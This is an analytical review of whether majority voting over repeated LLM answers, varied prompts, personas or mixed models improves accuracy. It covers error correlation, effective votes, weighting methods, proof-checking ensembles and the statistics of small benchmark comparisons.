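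Voting can hurt on many of the questions in a real test. In Bahuguna's runs on GPQA Diamond, voting over 64 answers instead of taking one lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose, by 2.7 points for Qwen and 4.0 for Llama. The largest loss on a single question was 47 points for Qwen and 46 for Llama, while the largest gains were 66 and 70.

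This imbalance comes from the number of options. A wrong answer can win a long vote only if it is at least as likely as the right one in a single answer. The right one's chance was then at most 50%, so voting can lower it by no more than 50 points. With four options, the right answer can win a long vote even if its chance in a single answer is barely more than 25%, so voting can raise it by almost 75 points. A minority of questions with large gains can therefore outweigh a majority with smaller losses. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) reports a similar split by difficulty, with voting helping on easy questions and making no difference or doing harm on hard ones.

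Voting can also make answers more consistent without making them more accurate. On the last invented test, the average run-to-run variance per question (p(1 − p), where p is the chance that the result is right) falls from 0.116 for single answers to 0.064 for five-vote results. A user who repeated the procedure would see the result change less often, but more of the settled answers would be wrong. Some users may accept this for the sake of consistency, but they shouldn't treat consistency as evidence of accuracy.

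### Correlation and effective votes

On any single question, repeated runs of one prompt are independent because each run samples its answer separately. Across a whole test, their results are correlated because some questions are harder than others. If one run gets a question wrong, the question is probably hard, so the next run is more likely to get it wrong too.

Let p_q be the chance of a right answer to question q, and p its average over the test. Two runs both get question q right with probability p_q², which averages to the mean of p_q² over the test. If the runs were unrelated, they would both be right with probability p². The difference between the two is the variance of p_q. Dividing by p(1 − p), the variance of a single right-or-wrong result, turns it into a correlation:

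$$\rho = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p_q)}{p\,(1-p)}$$

On the invented test with chances of 0.9 and 0.5, the variance of p_q is 0.04 and p(1 − p) is 0.21, so ρ is 0.04 / 0.21, or about 0.19. ρ is 0 when every question has a chance of 0.7, and 0.45 for the test with chances of 0.95 and 0.325. If a model always gets some questions right and always gets the others wrong, as nearly happens at a temperature near zero, ρ is 1 and extra runs add nothing.

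Correlation limits how much the votes can average out. Across questions, the share of right votes among N has this variance:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{share of right votes}) = \frac{p(1-p)}{N}\,\bigl[1 + (N-1)\rho\bigr]$$

Independent votes would have a variance of p(1 − p) divided by their number. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

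Eight votes with ρ = 0.3 are equivalent to 8 / 3.1, or about 2.6, independent votes. The effective number never exceeds 1/ρ, which is about 3.3 in this example, however large N becomes.

Several answers can amount to little more than one vote when they are highly correlated. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.96 among three trading signals from language models, which makes them equivalent to 1.03 independent votes. Their majority vote was right 59.9% of the time, compared with the 64.9% expected from three independent signals of the same accuracy.

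Different models can still make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, and took the majority label of 100 people as the right answer. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine votes equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. The models' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. In a simulation, independent judges with the same error patterns were right about 94% of the time. On two other sets of questions, the best single model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

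The effective number of votes describes how much the share of right votes varies, but it doesn't show whether the majority will be right or whether voting helps. Another invented test has a 0.8 chance of a right answer on 80% of the questions and a 0.3 chance on the rest. Its average chance is 0.7 and its ρ is 0.19, the same as on the test with chances of 0.9 and 0.5, so the two tests have the same effective number of votes. Five votes score 78.6% on the new test and 74.6% on the earlier one. The tests differ in how many questions have a chance below one half.

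*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) gives a formula that estimates the majority's accuracy from p and the effective number of votes, using a bell curve to approximate the distribution of the vote count. Whenever p is above one half, the formula predicts that more effective votes will help. It predicts about 72% for the invented test on which voting lowered accuracy to 67.8%. *Odds Law* proves the exact limit for two-option questions. With unlimited votes, the error rate equals the share of questions on which p_q is below one half, provided that p_q is never exactly one half. Shared difficulty that leaves p_q above one half on every question only slows the improvement from adding votes.

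### What a different prompt has to change

Rerunning one prompt can't change p_q, so it can't fix a question on which the most likely answer is wrong, but adding a different prompt might. If each vote uses one of two prompts at random, its chance of being right on a question is the average of the two prompts' chances. That average can be high enough to make the right answer the most likely one, even when it isn't under the first prompt alone.

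In this example, one prompt has a 0.95 chance of answering correctly on 60% of the questions and a 0.325 chance on the other 40%, its hard questions. A second prompt has the same pattern, and five votes are drawn from the two at random. The result depends on how much their hard questions overlap. In the last two rows, the second prompt's chance is ten percentage points lower on every question.

| Second prompt | Its accuracy alone | Five votes |
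|---|---|---|
| Finds the same questions hard | 70% | 67.8% |
| Hard questions unrelated to those of the first prompt | 70% | 74.9% |
| No hard questions in common | 70% | 79.6% |
| Unrelated hard questions, ten points worse throughout | 60% | 69.5% |
| No hard questions in common, ten points worse throughout | 60% | 72.7% |

A second prompt helps only if it changes which questions are hard without lowering average accuracy too much. A rewording that leaves the same questions hard has the same effect as rerunning the first prompt once more. With the prompt in the fourth row, many of the hard questions are different, but its accuracy is so much lower that the vote scores slightly below a single answer from the first prompt.

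Zheng and colleagues found that most of their models answer largely the same questions correctly whichever role they are given, so a set of role prompts is closer to the top row than to the third. Measuring how close requires experiments that compare varied prompts with the same number of reruns.

Adding a weaker model to a vote can still help if it does well on problems the others get wrong. Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada (2026), in *Best-of-∞*, combined two models on AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems. With unlimited votes, one model alone would score 90.0% and the other 73.0%, but a weighted mixture reaches 93.3%, a gain of one problem over the better model. They also prove that a user who takes only a single answer should always ask the better model, so mixing can help only when there are several votes.

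### Ways of combining the answers

A simple vote counts answers and needs no labelled data, meaning questions with known right answers. It does need answers that a program can match, such as numbers or option letters, so it doesn't directly apply to essays. Testing whether the vote beats asking once still takes labelled questions, since agreement alone can't show that.

The simple vote also gives good and bad prompts equal weight. Suppose three prompts make independent errors and are right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time on two-option questions. The majority answer is right 79.2% of the time, which is worse than using the best prompt alone.

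A system can average the probabilities that the model gives each option under different prompts, instead of counting each prompt's top choice as a vote. If there are two options and A's probabilities under three prompts are 0.55, 0.55 and 0.05, A wins the vote two to one, but its average probability is 0.38, so averaging selects B. This method needs no labels, but it requires access to the model's probabilities, and it helps only if those probabilities reflect how likely the answers are to be right.

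Weighting votes by probability often doesn't improve accuracy for sampled reasoning. Wang and colleagues weighted each vote by the probability the model gave to the whole written answer, adjusted for length. PaLM-540B scored 74.1% on GSM8K this way and 74.4% with an unweighted vote. The weights made little difference because the model gave right and wrong solutions similar probabilities. Without the adjustment for length, the weighted vote's score fell to 59.9%.

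Althoubi later compared seven ways of weighting votes by confidence with a simple vote, on eight models and five tests. None of the 280 combinations beat the simple vote after correction for multiple comparisons. The weighted vote picked the same answer as the simple vote 98.5% of the time, and when they differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time. In the smaller Qwen3 model, a high probability on the final answer was associated with right answers when reasoning was off and wrong answers when it was on, so a user would need labelled questions to know which way to apply the weight. *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking* (2026) favors weighting votes by confidence, which can still let errors cancel out, over picking one answer by its individual score.

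**Log-odds weights.** If the accuracy of each prompt is known, there is a better way to count. On a two-option question, a vote from a prompt with accuracy p_i multiplies the odds in favor of its answer by p_i / (1 − p_i). Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each vote gets this weight:

$$w_i = \log \frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

A prompt that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.2, and one that is right 60% of the time gets 0.4. The strong prompt therefore outvotes two weak ones, which fixes the example above. *Mixture of Complementary Agents for Robust LLM Ensemble* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1982 proof that this rule is optimal when the accuracies are known and the errors are independent given the right answer.

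Real prompts rarely meet those conditions. They tend to get the same questions wrong, so the rule counts the same evidence more than once. The accuracies also have to be estimated from labelled questions, and if there are only a few, the weights may reflect luck. When the prompts have similar accuracies, the weights hardly matter. For example, among five prompts with accuracies between 70% and 72%, any three outweigh the other two, as in a simple vote.

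**Weights learned from agreement.** *Ask Me Anything* (Arora, Narayan and colleagues, 2022) estimated the weights without any labels. In a simplified case, three prompts answer yes-or-no questions with independent errors, and their unknown accuracies are 90%, 80% and 70%. The 90% and 80% prompts will agree on 74% of the questions, the 90% and 70% prompts on 66%, and the 80% and 70% prompts on 62%. We can measure these rates without knowing any right answers, and they are enough to solve for the three accuracies as long as the prompts do better than chance.

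The independence assumption failed in practice. When at least one of two prompts got a question wrong, both did about 40% of the time. That figure would be 25% for two independent prompts that are each right 60% of the time. Arora and colleagues therefore also estimated which prompts depended on one another and adjusted for it. They tested their method on 20 language tasks using GPT-J-6B, an open model with 6 billion parameters. It beat the simple vote by up to 8.7 points, but did worse on four tasks, by at most 1.0 point.

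Much of their larger headline gain, over ordinary prompts with worked examples, came from rewriting the tasks as open questions before combining any answers. On one test, rewriting raised the score from 25.0% to 83.3%, and combining added 0.6 points. On another, rewriting added 2.9 points and combining added 13.4. These results are from 2022 and a weak model. In Kohli's 2026 experiment, weighting by accuracy and a classic method that also estimates each voter's error rates from the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent voters, even with access to the right answers.

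Another model can summarise the answers by reading them all, with their reasoning, and writing a final one. Unlike a vote, this can detect a faulty step or reach an answer that nobody proposed. Zhang and colleagues found that it beats a simple vote on the final answers alone, but that adding a weak answer to the summarising model's input can make the result worse. The method needs no labels to run, though they used a few hundred labelled questions to choose which combinations of model and prompt to include. Choosing combinations that complemented one another and the summarising model was more reliable than choosing the most accurate ones or those that disagreed most, which did well only in some settings. They also note that answers to different prompts from one model are usually more alike than answers to one prompt from different models.

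A verifier checks individual answers and picks one, so it can choose an answer other than the most common one. Training a verifier takes labelled data. Wang and colleagues cite a version of GPT-3 trained on 7,500 solved problems, which scored 35% on GSM8K without a verifier and 55% with a trained one. Labels aren't needed when a program or a proof checker can test the answer.

Checking answers with a good verifier takes far fewer calls than voting. In an example from *Odds Law*, a solver is right 55% of the time, and a verifier accepts 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. Each check that an answer passes multiplies the odds that it is right by four, so five checks raise 55% to 99.9%. This takes a few dozen calls, compared with about 1,400 for voting. The calculation assumes that each check provides new evidence, but a model that rereads the same solution five times may miss the same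 mistake every time.

A verifier that chooses among sampled answers can pick the right one only if it was sampled. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, sampled 16 answers to each of 150 competition problems from three open reasoning models. The majority vote was right 78.4% of the time, and the right answer was among the 16 in 87.7% of cases. When the vote was wrong, the right answer was present only 43% of the time, so even a perfect verifier would have corrected fewer than half of the errors.

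New answers can get past that limit. Ma and Zhang generated eight more and replaced the vote's answer only if enough of them agreed on a different one. With a threshold of six, answers from programs that the model wrote and ran corrected 2.59 errors per 100 cases and introduced none. More reasoning from the same model rarely changed the result, because the new answers usually confirmed the original vote or didn't agree on an alternative. Using a more accurate model to generate the new answers corrected up to 9 errors per 100 cases. For the weakest of the three models, however, the combination was less accurate than a simple vote over the stronger model's eight answers.

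## Whether varied prompts add more than repeated sampling

A fair test compares eight prompts used once each with one prompt used eight times. Both sides should use the same temperature and the same method of combining the answers.

To compare varied prompts with repeated sampling, the researcher has to choose which prompt to repeat. The plain question is a weak baseline because each of the varied prompts may beat it alone. Repeating a typical prompt from the set tests whether mixing helps a user who doesn't know which prompt is best. Repeating the best prompt is the hardest test, and finding that prompt takes labelled questions. It should be chosen by its accuracy after voting, because the best prompt on a single call may not be the best after voting. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (2026) reports a case in which a model with lower single-call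 accuracy overtook another after voting.

### Seven reasoning prompts on a small model

An early test used the two easier opponents. Hu, Lau and colleagues (2024), in *Dipper*, gave 480 competition mathematics problems to Qwen2-Math-1.5B, a small model trained for mathematics, at a temperature of 0.7. Their seven prompts included "Let's think step-by-step to find the answer", an instruction to rephrase the question first, and one role-like prompt, "Answer this question as a scientist would." Every condition used seven calls and a majority vote:

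| Seven calls | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Plain question, seven times | 55.76% |
| One of the seven prompts, seven times (average over the seven) | 56.55% |
| All seven prompts, once each | 57.31% |

About half of the 1.55-point gain over the plain question came from using better prompts, and the other half, about four questions out of 480, came from mixing them. The average in the middle row includes the weaker prompts, so the best prompt repeated seven times may have matched or beaten the mix.

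Their full method, also called Dipper, starts with 200 prompts written by GPT-4o and picks a set that is both accurate and varied. A separate language model turns each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. If R is the table of these lists for the chosen prompts, and u_i is the accuracy of prompt i on 20 labelled questions, the set's score is:

$$\log\det(RR^{\top}) + \alpha \sum_i u_i$$

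The first term measures how much space the prompts span. Five paraphrases of "let's go step by step" point in nearly the same direction, so they score low. The constant α sets the weight of accuracy relative to variety. The program starts with the most accurate prompt and adds whichever prompt raises the score most.

A later version of the paper adds results for two newer small models, with nine calls per problem:

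| Nine calls | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question, nine times | 45.43% | 51.70% |
| Prompts drawn at random, favoring accurate ones | 46.98% | 53.50% |
| The nine most accurate prompts | 47.80% | 53.04% |
| Prompts chosen for accuracy and variety | 49.26% | 54.51% |

All three mixes beat the plain question, but it was again the only baseline. On Qwen2-Math-1.5B, most of the 200 prompts did better than no prompt, so better wording probably explains part of the gain on the newer models as well. Choosing prompts for variety added about 1.5 points (seven questions) over simply taking the most accurate ones. With Llama-3.1-8B on a word-sorting task, the mixes chosen without regard to variety did worse than plain repetition at every size. The full method also did worse than repetition with three or five calls, but scored four points higher with nine.

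*Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), a study of legal documents, also found small gains from variety. On 30 test items, voting over three identical calls changed the accuracy of four models by −0.40 to +0.41 points, while voting over three varied calls raised it by 0.19 to 1.11 points. The varied calls also requested a different form of output. A further sample of 93 items did not establish any benefit from voting.

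### Eight votes on olympiad problems

Nitarach (2026), in *Model Capability Dominates*, ran the comparison on a much stronger model and harder problems. The setting was the third AI Mathematical Olympiad, which allows one graphics processor and five hours for 50 problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. The model, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, made up to eight attempts at each problem at a temperature of 1.0 and could write and run Python code. The system stopped early if four attempts agreed, and otherwise took a vote that gave more weight to confident attempts.

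The original prompt told the model to explore, plan, solve step by step and verify. Nitarach wrote three alternatives:

- Small cases: try n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, find a pattern, then prove it.
- Backwards: list the constraints, narrow the search and construct an answer.
- Classify: identify the type of problem and apply the standard techniques for it.

The last column of this table is not in the paper. It gives the score each mix would get if it exactly matched the average of its parts, weighted by their number of votes.

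| Original | Small cases | Backwards | Classify | Problems solved | Average of the parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 39.3 (mean of 21 runs) | |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 40 | 38.6 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 40 | 38.2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 38 | 37.8 |
| 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 37 | |
| 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 39 | |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 36 | |

The scores don't support Nitarach's conclusion that performance falls steadily as the prompts become more varied, since two of the three mixes did slightly better than the baseline. They are also too noisy to show such a trend. The 21 baseline runs ranged from 34 to 42 with a standard deviation of 1.7, and Nitarach ran each of the other conditions in the table only once. Those scores were all within two standard deviations of the baseline's mean. An 80% chance of detecting a real difference of one problem would require about 45 runs of each condition, and the competition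 allowed Nitarach 42 submissions in total.

The three runs with a single alternative prompt averaged 37.3, two problems below the baseline, which is modest evidence that the alternatives are weaker. All three mixes scored above the average of their parts, so mixing may have recovered some of that loss, but the difference is only about one problem and could easily be luck. The experiment is compatible with a small gain from varied prompts, a small loss or no effect.

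The difference between models is much clearer than the difference between prompts. With the same eight attempts per problem, the smaller gpt-oss-20b solved 28, 30 and 35 problems in three runs, an average of 31.0, which is 8.3 fewer than the larger model. With 32 attempts per problem it solved only 26, because the time limit left less time for each attempt. Nitarach estimates that prompts change the score by about two problems either way, although the classify prompt alone scored 3.3 below the baseline. The gap between models is two and a half times as large as even that drop.

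### A correlation estimate that ignores the data

Nitarach's explanation for the result is that a temperature of 1.0 already makes the errors of different attempts unrelated, so varied prompts have nothing left to improve. The evidence is an error correlation estimated separately for each problem. If v of the N attempts are right, and p̂ = v/N, the estimate is:

$$\hat\rho = \frac{\dfrac{v(v-1)}{N(N-1)} - \hat p^2}{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)}$$

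The first fraction is the share of pairs of attempts in which both are right, and p̂² is the share expected if the attempts were unrelated. But p̂ comes from the same N attempts, and substituting v/N for it simplifies the top line:

$$\frac{v}{N}\left(\frac{v-1}{N-1} - \frac{v}{N}\right) = \frac{v}{N}\cdot\frac{v-N}{N(N-1)} = -\frac{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)}{N-1}$$

Dividing by p̂(1 − p̂) leaves

$$\hat\rho = -\frac{1}{N-1}$$

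The formula no longer depends on the number of right answers, so it gives −0.143 for any problem with eight attempts and −0.067 for any problem with 16. These are the values in the paper, and all 19 of its estimates have this form. Nitarach recognized that −0.5 is the lowest possible value for three attempts and therefore disregarded the size of those estimates, but still treated the negative sign of all 19 as evidence.

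The correlation that limits how much voting helps comes from some problems being harder than others, so an estimate has to compare problems. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at each of ten problems. It gets all eight right on seven problems, all eight wrong on two, and four right on the last. If we calculate the share of pairs of attempts in which both are right for each problem, average it over all ten, and use the overall accuracy of 75% for p̂, the correlation is 0.85. Nitarach's method uses each problem's own accuracy for p̂. The formula is undefined when p̂ is 0 or 1, so the method would leave out the first nine problems and report −0.143 from the tenth.

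The baseline runs suggest that the real correlation is high. If every problem had the same 78.6% chance of being solved in a run, the total would have a standard deviation of √(50 × 0.786 × 0.214), or 2.9 problems. The observed value of 1.7 implies a correlation of about 0.66 between the results of two runs on the same problem. This correlation is for results after voting, and single attempts may be less correlated. Still, it means that the model nearly always solves some problems and nearly always misses others, which left errors for varied prompts to fix.

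Nitarach may still be right that these prompts didn't fix them. Another run tested the idea at a temperature of 0.5, where repeated attempts are more alike and different prompts should help most. The equal mix of prompts solved 36 problems, and the original prompt alone solved 38. That difference between single runs is well within the noise, but it gives no sign of a benefit from mixing prompts.

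### Proof checks that look for different errors

The strongest evidence for varied prompts comes from a different task, judging whether written proofs of olympiad problems are correct. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) compared models' verdicts with those of human graders. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of correct proofs a model accepts and the share of flawed proofs it rejects. They also measured how often three repeated judgments of a proof agreed.

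The smaller open models' main weakness was accepting flawed proofs. On average they did this 13.3 percentage points more often than the leading commercial models, but they rejected correct proofs only 1.1 points more often. Sometimes a model repeated the faulty argument and approved it, and sometimes it filled a gap in the proof with its own argument and then treated the proof as complete. Repeating the same prompt tends to reproduce such mistakes.

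Naik and colleagues had Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, search for a set of prompts that would catch the errors in 140 flawed proofs. They told it to keep refining the set until at least one prompt caught each error. Across the resulting 12 prompts, gpt-oss-120b found all but three of the errors, compared with 108 using the strictest prompt alone. One prompt took advantage of the model's tendency to repair proofs by telling it to repair the proof and then reject it if any repair was necessary.

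These prompts also rejected too many correct proofs, so a second search looked for a set with the best balanced accuracy. The final ensemble makes 12 calls with eight different prompts. It uses a general grading prompt five times and each of these seven prompts once:

- Find the first step that is wrong or unjustified.
- Try hard to find a real flaw, ignoring trivial gaps.
- State what the problem requires and what the proof shows, and compare the two.
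- List every claim and decide whether any doubtful one is fatal.
- Check that the conditions of every theorem hold where the proof uses it.
- Apply different standards to geometry, algebra and number theory.
- Check that the proof covers every case.

The system accepts a proof if at least eight of the 12 calls accept it. This raised balanced accuracy by up to 9.1 points and agreement between repeated judgments by up to 15.9 points, compared with a single call using the best of three published prompts. The search used only gpt-oss-120b, but the gains carried over to three other open models.

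Naik and colleagues also ran the best single prompt 12 times, a stronger baseline than a single call. For this baseline, they used whichever voting threshold worked best on the test data, an advantage the ensemble didn't have. Averaged over three sets of proofs, the varied prompts still had higher balanced accuracy and gave more consistent results on both models tested. Merging all the instructions into one long prompt and running it once did no better than the ordinary prompt.

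Naik and colleagues identify the prompt repeated in the control only as the best-performing single prompt. If it was one of the published prompts, part of the ensemble's advantage may come from better prompts produced by the search.

A hypothetical example shows how the varied checks could help. Suppose the general prompt accepts a flawed proof two times out of three, and the ensemble accepts a proof when at least eight of its 12 calls do. With 12 general calls, the ensemble accepts the flawed proof 63% of the time. Suppose specialised checks then replace seven of those calls and accept the proof only 30% of the time, because some of them direct the model to the flaw. The ensemble now accepts the proof 10% of the time, and the chance that three repeated runs of the ensemble agree rises from 30% to 73%. Correct proofs can still pass almost as often. If the general prompt accepts a correct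 proof 90% of the time and the specialised checks accept it 80% of the time, the mixed ensemble accepts it 97% of the time, compared with 99.6% for 12 general calls.

The repeated prompt gives unstable verdicts because the expected number of acceptances is close to the threshold, so a few random changes flip the verdict. Naik and colleagues attribute the instability to correlation between identical calls, but repeated calls on one proof are independent of each other.

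Nitarach's prompts all asked the model to solve the whole problem, and the alternative prompts were probably weaker overall. A proof-checking prompt can instead have the model look for one kind of error and do that well. The search also selected prompts for catching errors that the others missed, whereas Nitarach chose strategies because they seemed different.

### Roles that fail on the same items

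Giving copies of one model different roles is the most common way to vary prompts, and it has produced much weaker results. Ji (2026), in *More Debate, Same Evidence*, built a panel of three copies of GPT-5.5 Chat to decide whether a passage of evidence supports a claim. One copy is a skeptic, prompted to look for contradictions and unsupported details. Another is an advocate, prompted to accept paraphrases and direct inferences, and the third is a domain expert, prompted to check names, quantities and relations. Each copy gives a verdict, reads the others' arguments and may revise its verdict, so a panel uses six calls. Fixed rules then combine the verdicts.

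Ji measured how often pairs of roles were wrong on the same items, using six sets of claims:

| Set of claims | Skeptic and advocate | Skeptic and expert | Advocate and expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four claims joined together | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| HaluEval (invented answers) | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| RAGTruth (answers based on retrieved text) | 0.52 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| VitaminC (small edits to Wikipedia facts) | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
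| SciFact (scientific claims) | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| WiCE (Wikipedia claims) | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.93 |
| All six | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.86 |

Given their overall correlations, the three roles are worth about 1.3 independent votes by the formula for effective votes. Some of their agreement may come from reading each other's arguments. The skeptic made different mistakes on the last two sets, but the rules settle the verdict as soon as two roles agree, and the advocate and the expert agree so often that they usually decide it before the skeptic can veto.

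Ji then used an automatic method to rewrite the role prompts, which gave seven alternative versions of the panel, and tested them on 120 new items. The best version got 71 right, compared with 64 for the original panel. It was right on every item that any other version got right, so no vote, weighting, or per-item choice among the seven could have beaten it. All versions failed on the other 49 items, and on 40 of those they rejected a claim that the evidence supported.

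The best version gained its seven answers on items where the original panel had declined to decide, which counted as wrong. The rewritten prompt made the panel more likely to commit to an answer but did not help it find anything new in the evidence. If prompts differ mainly in how readily the model commits, a prompt that makes it commit more often tends to solve the same items as the others plus a few more, and combining them adds nothing.

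Ji's experiment doesn't compare varied roles with repeated calls, since it has no condition in which GPT-5.5 Chat answers six times under one prompt. The only judge was another model, GPT-5 mini.

Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, supply such a control, though their persona condition also involved debate. They tested 23 open models on 100 questions from each of several tests. In a debate, three copies of a model answer, read each other's answers and revise them twice, which takes nine calls. The control asks the same model nine times and takes a vote. These are the average scores:

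| Test | One answer | Nine answers, vote | Debate, no personas | Debate, varied personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 87.9 | 91.0 | 91.2 | 88.5 |
| MMLU | 69.9 | 76.8 | 76.5 | 75.2 |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.6 | 80.6 | 78.3 | 73.9 |

The varied personas scored lower than plain repetition on all three tests. Ferreira and colleagues had chosen them to be as different in meaning as possible from a list of 50 odd characters, such as a Zen master who speaks in riddles. To test whether the variety caused the lower scores, they also ran 11 teams per model, ranging from the most similar personas to the most different. The most similar teams, each with three nearly identical personas, did worst. They scored 4.3 points lower than a debate without personas on GSM8K, 4.2 lower on MMLU and 7.3 lower on CommonsenseQA. Variety made the personas less harmful, with the most different team scoring 2.9 points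 higher than the most similar on MMLU, but debates without personas still did better.

More varied personas also didn't lead to more disagreement in the first round of answers (the correlation was −0.01). Prompts can differ greatly in meaning, whether judged by a reader or measured by a program, and still produce the same mistakes. Varying the temperature from 0.5 to 1.0 across the nine calls had no reliable effect either.

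Lower error correlation doesn't guarantee a better vote. In *Multiperspectivity as a Resource for Narrative Similarity Prediction*, Upravitelev, Solopova and colleagues (2026) gave three open models 31 personas and asked which of two stories was more like a third. Some personas were trained analysts, such as a literary critic, and others were ordinary people, such as a taxi driver. The analysts were slightly less accurate individually (71.0% against 71.7%), but their errors were less correlated (0.39 against 0.46). Their combined vote scored 76.0% and the ordinary people's scored 75.3%, a difference of one or two items out of 200. The researchers ran each persona ten times, but didn't compare the 31 personas with one persona voting 31 times.

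### Varying the model as well as the prompt

Mixing models is another way to add variety. *Reasoning Consensus* (2026) compares 12 answers from one model with three answers from each of four models, on 1,619 questions. At least one answer was right for 93.6% of questions with the mixture, and for 83.4% to 87.0% with a single model, even though the mixture contained fewer right answers on average than either of the two best models alone. Turning all of that coverage into accuracy would require an oracle that picks a right answer whenever there is one.

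Zhang and colleagues combined eight models with five prompts each, and their tables allow a rough comparison between varying the model and varying the prompt. On each of their three tests, one model was the most accurate under every prompt, though it was a different model each time. A vote that uses the best model for each prompt therefore combines one model's answers to five prompts.

| Test | Best single answer | One model, five prompts | Eight models, one prompt each | All 40 answers |
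|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics, five options | 50.4 | 58.0 | 58.3 | 62.7 |
| CLadder (causal reasoning, yes or no) | 80.3 | 79.3 | 81.6 | 79.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | 65.7 | 73.6 | 71.9 | 74.7 |

Five votes from the best model did about as well as eight votes from different models, some of which were much weaker. The researchers didn't run one prompt five times for comparison, so the gain from using five prompts could come from voting alone. They also told the models not to write out their reasoning, and most of the models are now old.

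A weak model in the mixture can cancel the benefit of variety. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), voting across five different models averaged 78.1% accuracy over ten tests, compared with 65.5% for the average member. The best member alone scored 84.7%, and the researchers could identify it in advance from separate data.

Ferreira and colleagues also found that results depended on the strength of the models. In their debates between three different models, teams of strong models averaged 93.7%, teams of middling ones 87.0% and teams of weak ones 75.6%. Once they accounted for the strength of the members, teams drawn from more model families did no better. Voting over nine separate answers from the same teams beat debate by about one point. On knowledge questions, some teams of weak or middling models beat their best member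 by more than ten points. But the team had nine answers and its best member only one, so this doesn't show that the mixture beats nine answers from the best member.

### When varied prompts pay

Varied prompts are most promising when the usual prompt repeatedly leads to the same mistake and someone can write an instruction that avoids it, as in proof checking. General strategies such as "work backwards", and characters such as a skeptic or a taxi driver, do not target a specific mistake. The varied prompts also have to be about as accurate as the usual prompt, unless they are much better on the questions it gets wrong.

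Mixing prompts can also protect users from a bad prompt when they have no labelled questions to test prompts on. Niimi (2025), in *Stable LLM Ensemble*, asked Llama-3.1-8B to rate 1,000 restaurant reviews with five prompts that differed only in their worked example. At a high temperature, four of the prompts scored between 66.1% and 75.6%, and the fifth scored 27.5%. The median of the five ratings scored 76.2%, slightly better than the best prompt and far better than the worst. At a lower temperature, the combined rating scored 71.4%, below the best prompt's 73.5%.

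Switching to a stronger model, if affordable, is likely to help more than varying a weaker model's prompts. The two OpenAI models Nitarach tested differed by far more than any of the prompts did. Mixing models makes most sense when several have similar accuracy but fail on different questions.

A user with some labelled questions can check whether a second prompt is worth adding by running each prompt twice. If the two prompts share as many errors as two runs of the same prompt do, adding the second is no more useful than running the first again. If they share clearly fewer errors and are similarly accurate, mixing them may well beat repeating one prompt. The user can check this on held-out questions by comparing votes from the mix and from one repeated prompt, using the same number of calls for each.

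## How far a small test set can be trusted

Comparing two prompts on held-out questions requires enough questions to tell a real gain from chance. Published comparisons often don't show how large a difference chance alone could produce. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) states that only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers report any statistics.

### The margin of error on one score

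If a model gets a share p of n questions right, the standard error of its score is:

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The formula treats the questions as a random sample from a much larger pool of similar ones. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, defends this assumption because researchers mostly use a test to measure a skill, and care little about the particular questions in it. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. It is widest when the model gets half the questions right:

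| Number of questions | Example | Margin at 50% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | the politeness study described below | ±13.9 points |
| 198 | GPQA Diamond | ±7.0 |
| 254 | AQuA-RAT | ±6.1 |
| 500 | | ±4.4 |
| 2,410 | Zheng and colleagues' MMLU questions | ±2.0 |
| 14,042 | all of MMLU | ±0.8 |

Most role effects in controlled studies are no larger than a few points. In Kong and colleagues' 2023 experiment, for example, a plain math teacher role raised accuracy on AQuA-RAT by 3.6 points. When two prompts are tested on separate samples of questions, the margin of error on the difference between their scores is about 1.4 times the margin on one score, or almost ten points with 198 questions per prompt.

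Even the 14,042 questions in MMLU can be too few to rank models with similar scores. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) compared all 36 pairs of nine models using their published MMLU scores, correcting for the number of comparisons. Three of the eight gaps between adjacent models in the ranking, of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points, were not significant. Only the average scores were public, so the test had to treat the models as if they had answered different questions. The individual answers would have allowed a more sensitive test.

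### Only the disagreements count

Researchers usually test two prompts on the same questions, which allows a paired comparison. Only the questions that the model gets right with one prompt and wrong with the other are evidence about which prompt is better.

Suppose a new prompt fixes f answers that the old one got wrong and breaks b answers that the old one got right. The gain and its standard error are:

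$$\text{gain} = \frac{f-b}{n}, \qquad \mathrm{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{f+b-\frac{(f-b)^2}{n}}$$

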